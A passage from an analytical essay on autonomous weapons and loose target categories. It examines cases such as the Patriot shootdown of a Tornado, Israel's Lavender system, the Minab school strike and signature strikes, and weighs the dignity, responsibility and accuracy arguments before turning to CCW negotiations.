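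The air defence finding is limited evidence that human control eroded. A missile may leave a crew too little time for any real assessment, so human control of each shot was perhaps never possible. Another article in War on the Rocks cites ship self-defence as a case where having a human in the loop can work less well than having none, and warns that illusory control may distract people from better solutions. To support the erosion argument, Bode and Watts would need to show that standards from missile defence carried over to weapons aimed at people. Their catalogue of munitions shows that the range of targets widened, but not that air defence was the cause.

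### What is supposed to stop the drift

Military lawyers can reply that the existing checks are stronger than this account implies. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting, but he thinks the Pentagon already applies such a standard in effect, "albeit in a disjointed form".

Rules of engagement are the most immediate check. They have sometimes increased human control, as with the Royal Air Force's Brimstone missile in Afghanistan, which is a counterexample to the slide towards less control. But a commander with the authority to tighten the rules can often loosen them too. In the example of the invented base, the worst phrase came from the rules of engagement.

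Weapons reviews work best against sudden change. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal, but a gun is less clearly "new" after a software update or a longer approval period. The directive's test of substantial change is better, but its result depends on which versions reviewers compare. Five small changes may all pass if reviewers compare each version only with the previous one. Comparing each version with the one that officials first approved would show the total change and take little extra work.

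Testing and commanders' desire for predictable weapons discourage the use of unreliable machines but not of broad target categories, because a gun that fires at every fast boat is predictable.

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable if they fail to act when they know, or have reason to know, that subordinates are committing war crimes. This gives them a strong motive to ask what a weapon will do. But liability requires a crime, and much of an approval rule's gradual loss of force could be lawful. The Cove adds that commanders may be unable to fully audit the systems whose recommendations they use.

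Anyone making a slope argument also has to show that each step is likely once the last has happened, because the probabilities multiply. Getting from missiles to people takes four moves. If each had a 70 per cent chance of following the one before, the chance of all four would be 24 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be 66 per cent. Earlier moves may also make later ones easier, since a base that already has munitions on weekly approvals needs only new wording to reach the fifth step, but whoever makes the argument has to show that too.

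### Which moves are likely?

The Phalanx gun is a precedent for the first two moves, since its listed targets now include small fast boats. This shows that the target category has widened, but not that crews let the gun choose boats by itself.

Attacking launch trucks at long range is plausible, since the munitions exist and jamming gives armies a reason to do without a radio link. American policy would normally require senior officials to decide on such a use. The last move, approving "hostile intent" as a target category and letting the weapon judge it, has the least evidence behind it. Many munitions have target profiles for people, but that is far from enough to show that an army has made this move.

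Public statements by American officials, collected by DiNapoli, support the premise that pressure keeps pushing towards less human control. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy told a Senate hearing that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, to decide "at the speed of relevance". In 2021, though, a colonel working on defences against small drones said that his side had no authority to take the human out. In 2024 the Pentagon's AI chief, Craig Martell, doubted that every autonomous decision could always have a human in the loop. The pressure is real, but so far at least some of it has been open argument about policy, which legislators can hear and answer.

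The claim that existing checks let small changes through is strongest for how long approvals last and how quickly targets are reviewed, because neither the directive nor IHL sets a numerical limit on either. It is weakest for a change from targeting equipment to targeting people, which immediately ends the directive's exemptions. The experiments do not support the claim that trained officers approve whatever a machine suggests, at least when they can check the evidence themselves. They provide much less evidence about how an officer would act near the end of a long shift with several hundred targets left to review.

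## What has happened where target categories were broad?

Armies have used broad target categories in war for decades, and some of the results are public. When a strike kills the wrong people, the cause may be a broad category, but it may also be misread sensor data, a rushed check or intelligence that was years old. It helps to separate the cases by who or what applied the category: an automatic weapon with a crew watching, software whose suggestions people approved, a weapon that reportedly found its own targets, or people working without such machines.

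### A Tornado that matched the description of a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the American-led invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. Patriot is an air defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's screen showed such a missile heading straight for the Patriot's operators.

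The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, describes a loose target profile for anti-radiation missiles. The computer recognised these missiles by their flight path and other features, including a failure to answer an electronic "friend or foe" query. Its criteria were based on the many types available worldwide. The board of inquiry called them "very broad" and thought they should have been "much tauter", based on the known threat from Iraq. A jet losing height on its way home could meet the criteria. This was a profile error because the Tornado did meet them.

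The crew launched the missile themselves, so a human was in the loop. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, which here refers to the battery operating without full links to its headquarters because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew therefore could not see the wider picture of air traffic, which might have helped them recognise the track as friendly.

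The criteria's share of the blame is hard to judge. The board named eight contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), a defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault that the crew did not know about. The board concluded that an encrypted reply would have prevented both the classification and the attack. Delaying fire would probably also have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it once its flight path changed.

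A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met Patriot's criteria. Yet this was the only RAF aircraft lost in the war, presumably in large part because other aircraft answered the query. Because the criteria were so loose, the crew had to rely on the transponder, which failed on this flight.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli program that picks out people. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation based on Israeli intelligence sources, its formal target category was all suspected operatives in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones. The program reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with its examples of militants (Fortune, 2024). People with high scores became potential targets, and the list reportedly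 had as many as 37,000 names at one point.

The category is broad, but a lawyer could say roughly what it means. The score is harder to interpret. Someone had to set the threshold for counting a person as an operative, and that choice could add or remove thousands of names. The data behind the program also reportedly included some civil defence workers. If their habits helped define the program's profile of a militant, other rescue workers could have scored highly for doing their jobs.

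Longreads (2024) quotes the investigation as saying that, early in the war, officers were not required to examine the raw intelligence or to check thoroughly why the program had chosen someone. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was male. Officers reportedly did this despite knowing that the program made errors in about 10 per cent of cases and occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

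At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If the errors were spread evenly, about 3,700 people did not belong on the list. Checking that a target was male could catch women listed by mistake, but not men. The 3,700 figure is not a count of people killed in error, because the army did not attack everyone listed and it is unclear from the public accounts what counted as an error. A correctly matched person could also be a doubtful target, for instance if they belonged to the organisation but had no combat function.

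The Gospel, or Habsora, applies a different target category, buildings and facilities that militants may be using. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report that the system generates targets "almost automatically" and that a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". The Gospel has no public error rate, so nobody outside the army can compare its reliability with Lavender's. A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the military when people on Lavender's list came home, often to their families, so even a perfectly accurate list would not have protected those relatives.

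The army disputes much of this. It says that the computer's data is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions, according to *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2024). In a statement to *The Guardian*, it described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender exists. The investigation's sources are unnamed, and *Fortune* could not verify their account.

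Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a human decision. An officer who looks at a name for 20 seconds and authorises a bombing has made the final decision, so the army's statement and the sources' account could both be true. Records of how long reviewers spent, what they looked at and how often they said no would settle the matter, but the army has not published them. The experiment that found no automation bias among Israeli personnel cannot replace those records, because its participants were not working through tens of thousands of names in a war.

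### AI-assisted targeting in Syria and Iran

American forces had used AI to find targets well before the war in Gaza. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid on the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Project Maven's image recognition detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The blast killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

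Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but it was apparently a human who judged it a threat, perhaps because it was moving so close to the raid. If Barakat's account is true, better image recognition would not have helped him, but without Maven the commander might never have noticed the vehicle.

The scale was very different in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's average was one target every 86 seconds or less, although many teams were working at once and intelligence staff had compiled some of the target data years before.

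*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American officials said they relied on the Maven Smart System, a later version of the software, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Accounts differ on the role of Anthropic's Claude, which was built into the system. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* states that Claude does not directly create targets.

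One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Yeung (2026) reports in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* that Iranian officials count at least 156 dead, 120 of them children. Other counts are somewhat higher. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and American records still labelled the building as a military site. An intelligence analyst had noticed the building's change of use in 2019 and written a note about it, but according to The Decoder, nobody involved in the strike saw the note.

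People had several chances to discover the mistake. The Oman Observer's article explains that officers are supposed to check old target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency against newer imagery or data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings appeared in the platform that staff used to develop targets.

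Bloomberg's sources described a larger role for the software. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), they said that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended, and that some staff at the headquarters running the war trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

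Semafor's sources blame people and their old data. The head of a Ukrainian drone company, who had no inside knowledge, similarly told Military Times that "the main problem was not the AI" but how close the base was to the school. The old record looks like the root of the error, since Maven repeated a label that humans had written. But the software may have made the error harder to catch, because somebody might have used the time it saved to look at a recent photograph.

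The official inquiries have not settled this. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary American investigation had found the United States responsible. Investigators sent findings to the regional command in April, according to KEYT. A further review followed, and the Pentagon had published nothing by 26 November.

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, both at Minab and at a sports centre and residential area in Lamerd, where 22 civilians died. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's conclusion that the Americans had acted recklessly when they targeted the school, and that the failure to identify it went "beyond mere negligence". The State Department told CNN that the report was not credible, and the United States denies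 carrying out the Lamerd strike. There is no public account of how the Lamerd target was chosen or whether software suggested it.

Minab is limited evidence about vague categories, because "Revolutionary Guard naval base" is a fairly clear description and the planners had a particular building in mind. The category would have worked well if their information had been correct. The case does show that even when a human has selected the exact target, approval provides little protection if nobody checks for outdated information.

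### Weapons said to have found their own targets

The best-known claim about an autonomous attack comes from a UN panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya. In 2021, the panel reported that drones had pursued supply convoys and retreating soldiers loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data link to its operator, with a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

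The panel listed the Kargu-2 together with remotely piloted drones and other loitering munitions, and said that these had "remotely engaged" the convoys and soldiers. It did not identify any strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its target, say that one had killed anybody, or explain what the weapon's target profile contained. Newspapers soon announced that a drone had hunted down humans by itself for the first time, which the panel had not said. Just Security notes that the maker, STM, disputes that the weapon is fully autonomous and says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes in full.

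The two descriptions could both be accurate, the panel's about what the weapon was able to do and STM's about how its customers are supposed to use it. Outsiders cannot tell what happened without flight records or a witness who knew which mode the crew had selected. It is reasonable to count the Libyan case as a possible autonomous attack, but not a confirmed one.

Russia's V2U is a more recent candidate. According to Just Security, Russia deployed it in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition. Its sensors and software let it operate where jamming cuts off radio control, and it can reportedly perceive, select and attack a target without an operator. If so, it meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. However, the claim comes from an enemy's intelligence service. Engineers can examine a captured drone to learn, for example, whether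 its computer is powerful enough to do this, but they may not be able to tell from a wreck what the software counted as a target on a particular flight.

Much of the autonomy in Ukraine's own drones begins after a person has chosen the target. The operator marks a vehicle on a screen, and the drone follows it through the end of the flight, when jamming is often worst. The American Switchblade 600 is similar, and earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing the link to the operator. Under the US directive, such weapons are semi-autonomous. Operation Spiderweb also fits this pattern, because operators chose the target groups.

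In October 2023 the journalist David Hambling reported in *New Scientist* that a Ukrainian drone called the Saker Scout could recognise 64 types of Russian military object, and that its developers said it had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. A list of 64 types is far more exact than "hostile vehicles", though it would not solve the problem of captured tanks. But in March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, found that Ukraine had automated parts of the mission, especially navigation and final guidance, but had not reached full autonomy on the battlefield.

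More recent reporting often uses the cautious label "semi-autonomous". *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, March 2026) referred to AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. This does not rule out more autonomous attacks. A drone that loses its link may continue towards the tank its operator marked or look for another one, and the two attacks could look identical from the ground. Ukraine has not published the rules or target profiles that determine which of these its drones are allowed to do.

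### Signature strikes and alleged drug boats

Long before the V2U, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used "signature strikes" in its drone campaign in Pakistan to kill people whose names it did not know but whose behaviour matched a pattern it associated with militants. Analysts themselves judged who matched the pattern, using video and other intelligence. They often had far more time than the Patriot crew and could watch a compound for days.

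Having more time to watch people did not make the target category exact. In 2012 the journalists Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported a joke among American officials that the CIA would mistake three men doing jumping jacks for a terrorist training camp. Sceptics in the government also worried about men loading fertiliser onto a truck, who might be bomb makers or farmers. Watching the truck for longer would not necessarily settle which they were. Somebody would have to follow it to its destination or already know who the men were.

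Becker and Shane also reported that the government in effect counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless explicit intelligence proved him innocent after his death. This rule wasn't used to choose targets, but it could hide the faults of a loose target category. If a strike killed four farmers and nobody investigated, they would be recorded as combatants, and the people who reviewed the signature would see no reason to change it.

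In July 2016 the Obama administration's Director of National Intelligence denied that the government deemed all military-age men near a target to be combatants. He estimated that 473 American strikes outside areas of active hostilities between 2009 and 2015 had killed 64 to 116 non-combatants. By his account, outside organisations' estimates ranged from more than 200 to slightly more than 900. These totals include deaths from strikes on named people, so they do not give an error rate for signature strikes. But the gap between the government's and the outside estimates suggests that the count depends heavily on who must prove whether an unidentified dead man was a combatant.

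In January 2015, a strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan border killed two hostages, the American aid worker Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House later said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had shown no sign of them. The compound may well have been what analysts thought it was, but their description did not account for prisoners whom the cameras could not see.

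In the American strikes on alleged drug boats, people rather than weapons appear to choose the targets, using intelligence that the government has mostly kept secret. The government describes the targets as vessels that smuggle drugs for organisations it has designated as terrorist. The first strike, on 2 September 2025, killed 11 people in the Caribbean. By the end of that year the campaign had killed more than 100 people there and in the eastern Pacific, and it continued in 2026.

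We know some of what those people check. After a briefing in October 2025, Representative Sara Jacobs said officials had told lawmakers that they did not need to identify the individuals on a boat before striking it. The target description therefore applies to the vessel, and everyone aboard is attacked with it, including any passenger or unwilling crew member. That month the military rescued two survivors of a strike on a semi-submersible and sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. Ecuador released its citizen because prosecutors had no evidence that he had committed a crime there. He may still have been smuggling drugs, but the grounds for killing him were evidently not enough to keep him in custody.

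Many lawyers object to the whole category, however carefully the military applies it. The administration argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels and that the crews are unlawful combatants. Critics reply that drug smuggling is a crime, not an armed attack, so the crews are civilians whom the military may not target. If the critics are right, better intelligence would spare fishermen but would not make strikes on actual smugglers lawful.

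The first strike also showed that people can fail to treat survivors differently from the original target. Two men survived the explosion, and a follow-up strike killed them. The White House defended the follow-up strike as lawful. Many legal experts disagreed, because even in an armed conflict the law protects shipwrecked people who are no longer fighting. A commander had information about these particular survivors and time to consider it, so the decision can't be blamed on a target profile.

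### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who or what applied the category | What people reportedly checked | What seems to have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot's computer | The "friend or foe" reply, in about a minute | Broad criteria, a faulty transponder and missing links |
| Lavender | Software that scored people | Often only that the target was male | A broad category, known errors and a cursory check |
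| Minab school | Old human records, repeated by Maven | Apparently no recent imagery | Stale information about one building |
| Kargu-2 and V2U | Possibly the weapon | Unknown | Unknown |
| Signature strikes | Analysts | Behaviour, sometimes over days | Innocent behaviour could match the signature |
| Drug boats | Military and intelligence staff | The boat's suspected links, not each person's identity | The category itself may be unlawful |

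The clearest examples of harm from a loose category are the strikes in which people, not weapons, chose the targets. The problem can therefore arise without autonomy, and requiring a person to choose each target would not have prevented it. People can also choose a precisely described target and still destroy a school, as happened at Minab.

In the Tornado, Lavender and Minab cases, the people approving the attack had little information beyond the description that the machine or the old record gave them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol for a missile, Lavender's reviewers saw a name on a list, and the Minab planners saw a building with a military label. A human check is worth much more if it draws on separate evidence, such as the battalion's air picture or last month's satellite photograph. Separate evidence is not always enough, however. In the signature strikes,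 more video could not settle which behaviour the CIA should count as militant.

These cases do not give a reliable error rate, because most are public only because something went wrong, while a correct strike on an anonymous radar may never appear in the news. They also cannot show whether autonomous weapons would apply a loose category better or worse than people do. To judge that, investigators would need at least a few attacks where they knew the target profile, the search area, what the weapon struck and whether any human intervened. Public accounts of the Kargu-2 and V2U do not include all four for any strike. Military logs may contain the evidence, but a weapon that attacks by exploding usually destroys the copy stored on board.

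## Is it wrong to kill people because they fit a description?

Even if investigators obtained full records and found that a weapon applied a loose category more accurately than soldiers do, many people would still object to killing people that way. In its 2019 note on targeting people, Article 36 distinguishes the fear that an autonomous weapon will strike the "wrong people" from the complaint that it targets "people wrongly", even when they are lawful targets. Better records could settle only whether the weapon strikes the wrong people.

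The law already lets armies kill people because they fit a description, so that can't be the whole of what is wrong with autonomous weapons doing it. A pilot may bomb a barracks full of enemy soldiers whose names nobody knows. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017), formerly the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, makes one of the fullest moral cases against these weapons, yet accepts that commanders may target people by category. Anyone who shares his view has to explain what more an attacker owes to a person who may lawfully be killed.

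### Nobody considered this person

Heyns argues that a person must consider each case before a weapon kills someone. People who write a targeting program, or activate a weapon that runs it, decide to kill "in advance, in the abstract, and based on hypothetical scenarios". He compares this to a mandatory death penalty, under which judges must sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria. Even people who accept some executions may find such a law intolerable, because the judge cannot consider whether this particular person should die.

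When a human being considers whether to kill someone, that person has a chance of mercy. In December 1943 a German pilot, Franz Stigler, found a badly damaged Allied bomber. He could lawfully have shot it down, and would have qualified for a medal, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns writes that killing in war must pass two barriers. The law must permit it, and a human being must also think it warranted in the particular case. A fully autonomous weapon removes the second barrier. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) adds that when a weapon attacks because a target matches a description, people can explain what caused a death but perhaps can't give a reason that justifies it.

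Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, looks for the root of this intuition in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that whatever we do intentionally to another person "must be aimed at him as a subject". On this view, an attack in war can meet that standard if the attacker acknowledges the enemy as a person and attacks because of what makes them a combatant. When a machine picks the target, there seems to be nobody on the attacking side to acknowledge them. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* similarly suggests that if it is wrong to treat people as mere means, it seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them.

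The best reply is that much of modern warfare also fails this test. Sparrow points out that an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know who is there, and that a mine kills whoever happens to trigger it. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in a response also titled *Robots and Respect*, call the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". Soldiers who can see their enemy also go by a description. They notice a uniform and a rifle and shoot, often within a second. Stigler is famous because what he did was unusual.

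Artillery is a better example for this reply than mines, since many states have banned anti-personnel mines and the ICRC uses them to illustrate how people can remove themselves from a decision to kill. But a gun crew normally shells a place that somebody has chosen because of what they believe is there now. If a munition searches a district for a week for a type of person, nobody has thought about the person it strikes or the street at the moment of the strike. Heyns requires deliberation somewhere in the chain of decisions that leads to an attack, not over every shot. So the dignity argument is fairly strong against long, wide searches for people, and much weaker against a machine that releases the weapon at a place and time people have examined.

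Sparrow falls back on a more modest claim. If the robot is only a tool, he argues, whether using it is disrespectful depends partly on shared convention. Mutilating a corpse is wrong because it expresses contempt, even though it doesn't hurt the dead soldier, and he thinks public hostility to killer robots shows that people see using them as an expression of contempt too.

The polls that the ICRC collects only partly support this. In a 2017 Ipsos survey of 11,500 people in 25 countries, 56 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and 24 per cent favoured them, but opposition ranged from 69 per cent in Russia to 31 per cent in India. In an earlier survey, 81 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and 53 per cent opposed remotely controlled drones. Some of those respondents said that humans should always make life-or-death decisions. Others distrusted the technology or wanted someone to remain responsible,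 reasons that have little to do with contempt for the enemy. The polls are also old, and familiarity may have changed people's minds since.

The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) calls the objection's idea of dignity distinctly Western and individualistic, and notes that China's submissions to the UN talks included almost all the other objections but not this one. It also points out that the violations would often be invisible in practice. The charge of Western bias doesn't fit Heyns well, because he builds his case on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which explicitly protects dignity. Invisibility also does little to excuse a violation, since mutilating a corpse is wrong even if nobody will ever find it.

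### Who answers for a loose category?

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft run by sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He asks whom a court could fairly punish. The programmers may have warned buyers of the risk, or the machine may have learned to act in ways they could not predict. The commander did not control its choice. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who is independent enough that the adults in charge do not really control what happens, but too young to bear the blame. Philosophers call this lack of anyone to blame the responsibility gap. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

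Sparrow's responsibility gap comes from the machine's independence. He accepts that a merely unpredictable weapon may be like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shelling takes responsibility for shells that go astray. A vague target category can create a similar gap with a much simpler machine. In the invented case of the families fleeing in three cars, the operator and the engineer each made a decision, but neither decided to attack families. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, list others who might be responsible, including manufacturers and weapons reviewers. Any of them could plead a limited role or the complexity of the system.

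One answer is that whoever approved the category is responsible for what it covered. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already offers a way to divide responsibility. A senior officer could agree beforehand to answer for whatever the weapon does. Robillard, in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), goes further, writing that there are "no killer robots, just us". If that is right, every choice the machine seems to make is a human choice, and investigators only have to find out who made it.

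This is largely convincing. An officer who approves a phrase without asking what the weapon will do with it has already done something wrong, like a driver who sets off with a covered windscreen. We can fairly blame them for deaths they would have foreseen if they had asked. But they may have asked and received a false answer, or their superiors may have ordered them to use the weapon and kept the profile secret. Punishing the officer would then be scapegoating, and the blame should go to whoever withheld the information.

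Whether a promise to take the blame can close the gap is a harder question. Oimann and Tollon (2024) trace much of the dispute to an older disagreement about what responsibility is. Some philosophers think that people either are or aren't responsible before anyone blames them. On that view, no regulation can make an innocent officer guilty. Others think that our practices of holding each other to account come first, which gives an army more room to settle who is responsible by naming someone to answer for what happens.

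Even if an officer is guilty of something, it may not be the wrong that matters to the relatives. Sparrow thinks that grieving families are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. The operator in the convoy case could admit to being careless about everyone in the district, but could not explain why these families were killed, because the operator never had a reason for killing them.

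### Stand-ins for a fighter

A profile for fighters must rely on stand-ins such as age, sex, clothing or gait, so innocent people who share those features carry most of the risk. Article 36 reports the criticism that the categories behind American signature strikes were "gendered and racialised" and so weakened the protection of civilian men of military age. IHL prohibits adverse distinction between people on grounds such as race, sex or religion. Article 36 considers it especially hard to justify targeting people by features they can't easily change, such as age.

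An average error rate can hide this kind of unfairness. Suppose a town has 10,000 civilians, of whom 2,000 are men of fighting age, and a weapon wrongly flags 100 civilians. Its makers can truthfully report an error rate of 1 per cent. But if 96 of those 100 are men of fighting age, the rate is 4.8 per cent for them and 0.05 per cent for everyone else, which makes them 96 times as likely to be flagged by mistake. A profile based on gait could similarly flag people with artificial legs by mistake more often than others.

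Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that a profile is much easier to examine than a soldier's prejudices. Testers can run the software on the same scene a thousand times, changing only the clothes, and count how often its output changes. Nobody can run that test on a frightened young soldier at a checkpoint, who may not know what he assumes about men in certain clothes. When testers find a bias in the software, engineers may be able to correct it in every weapon at once.

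That is an advantage only if someone is able and willing to look. Article 36 points to the secrecy of companies and armed forces, and to opaque algorithms. Deleting "male" from the profile may not help, since height and clothing can reveal much the same thing. Testers also need to know who in their data really was a fighter. If the army's records count every dead young man as a combatant, as the American government reportedly once did, the software will look most accurate where it is most biased. A biased profile also endangers people everywhere the army uses it, not just at one checkpoint as a prejudiced soldier would. The reply is therefore a good argument for requiring separate error rates for each group, but not for trusting a weapon that nobody has tested this way.

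### If machines killed fewer civilians

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known moral case for autonomous weapons. As Sparrow summarises it, a robot can take risks to make sure of a target, doesn't panic or seek revenge, may have better sensors, and can quickly combine information from many sources. Sparrow agrees with Arkin that soldiers often behave badly in war. If machines would kill fewer civilians, refusing to use them would mean more civilian deaths, and those civilians have dignity too. Jenkins and Purves suggest that if it is permissible for an army to send soldiers, and the army could expect machines to kill fewer civilians, sending the machines is compatible with respect.

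Heyns accepts that very many lives could be at stake and would still forbid full autonomy. He compares this ban to the bans on torture and mass surveillance, which human rights defenders uphold even when breaking them might save people. The comparison with torture seems weak, because nobody has the right to torture, but a human may lawfully kill a soldier. A soldier killed by an autonomous weapon loses only the chance that a human would have held back. It is hard to see why that chance, often tiny, should outweigh a large number of civilian lives.

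Sparrow objects to judging autonomous weapons by whether they kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A soldier who carelessly kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. That's true, but a commander who must choose between a unit likely to kill three and a weapon likely to kill two isn't making an excuse. Sparrow also warns that civilians who prefer the weapon haven't consented to it, since both options threaten them. Even without their consent, the commander has a strong reason to choose the smaller threat.

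A less obvious weakness of the argument is that "fewer errors" means little unless people agree on what counts as an error. Suppose a machine and a group of soldiers each attack 100 people. The machine kills 5 people whom everyone regards as unlawful targets, and 10 civilians who assemble roadside bombs in a workshop. The soldiers kill 10 clearly unlawful targets and none of the bomb-makers.

| | Errors if bomb-makers are lawful targets | Errors if they are not |
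|---|---|---|
| Machine | 5 | 15 |
| Soldiers | 10 | 10 |

The machine makes half as many errors as the soldiers if the critics of the ICRC's guidance are right about bomb-makers, but 50% more than the soldiers if the ICRC is right. With a category as loose as "hostile persons", far more than ten cases in a hundred might be disputed, and a claim that the machine was safer would mostly reflect the views of whoever labelled the test data.

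A lower error rate can also come with more deaths. If the machine's error rate is half the soldiers' but the army attacks four times as often, twice as many people die by mistake. Heyns adds that a weapon set to use all the force the law allows would kill lawful targets whom soldiers might have spared, and a count of civilian deaths would leave those deaths out.

Arkin's case is strongest where people would rarely disagree about what counts as a target. Sparrow grants that machines might prove more reliable than people against submarines, aircraft or tanks in a confined area, although recognising crews who are surrendering or helpless would remain difficult. Anyone refusing a more accurate weapon in these cases would need a very good reason. The dignity argument is also weakest here, because people have limited the weapon's search so tightly.

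### Would an exact category make the killing right?

If states agreed on an exact category, "uniformed soldiers of this brigade who are not wounded or surrendering", and engineers built a weapon that recognised it perfectly, the approving officer would know what they had authorised, so it would be fair to hold them responsible for it. Sparrow's original gap would be the only one left, and only if the machine could depart from its instructions. Arkin's comparison would also have an agreed measure of error. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* advises campaigners to insist that only humans should make life-and-death decisions, rather than rely mainly on the difficulty of telling soldiers from civilians, which technology might overcome.

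A more precise description would not protect dignity. A soldier of that brigade would still die without anyone having thought about him, just as a mandatory death penalty is no better for having exact criteria. In an example from Heyns, people identify a particular enemy commander and send a machine into the building where he is, programmed to strike soon after it enters. Heyns thinks this could count as meaningful human control, and it might spare civilians whom a bomb would kill. It may be acceptable because people chose this man, in this place, shortly before the attack. An equally exact description of a thousand men would not involve that kind of individual choice.

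Exactness does not remove bias either. "Men aged 16 to 45" is fairly exact, but it is a terrible target category. Exact wording at least lets a lawyer see the problem and object, whereas a vague phrase like "persons showing hostile intent" can conceal that the software applies the same rule.

Vague orders do less harm when the people who receive them will look at the target, because a soldier who sees children in the first car can let the convoy pass. A weapon programmed to hold fire when it detects children would also spare the family, but only if somebody had thought of that exception. Killing people whom nobody has considered is therefore wrong even when the category is precise, and vagueness makes it worse because the officer has not properly considered the category either.

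## What limits on target categories are states negotiating?

States negotiate limits on target categories mostly in Geneva, under the CCW. The convention has general provisions and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include all the major military powers, according to Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch government statement. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. Anything they agree on therefore has the support of the major military powers, but drafters must find wording that none of those powers will reject.

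A Group of Governmental Experts drafts the text. It was instructed to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding (United Nations, 2025). The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of talks. The group reached consensus on 4 September 2026 (Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026).

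### Which weapons does the text cover?

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The description applied even if a person had set the target's parameters, so an operator who approved "hostile vehicles" would still be using an autonomous weapon.

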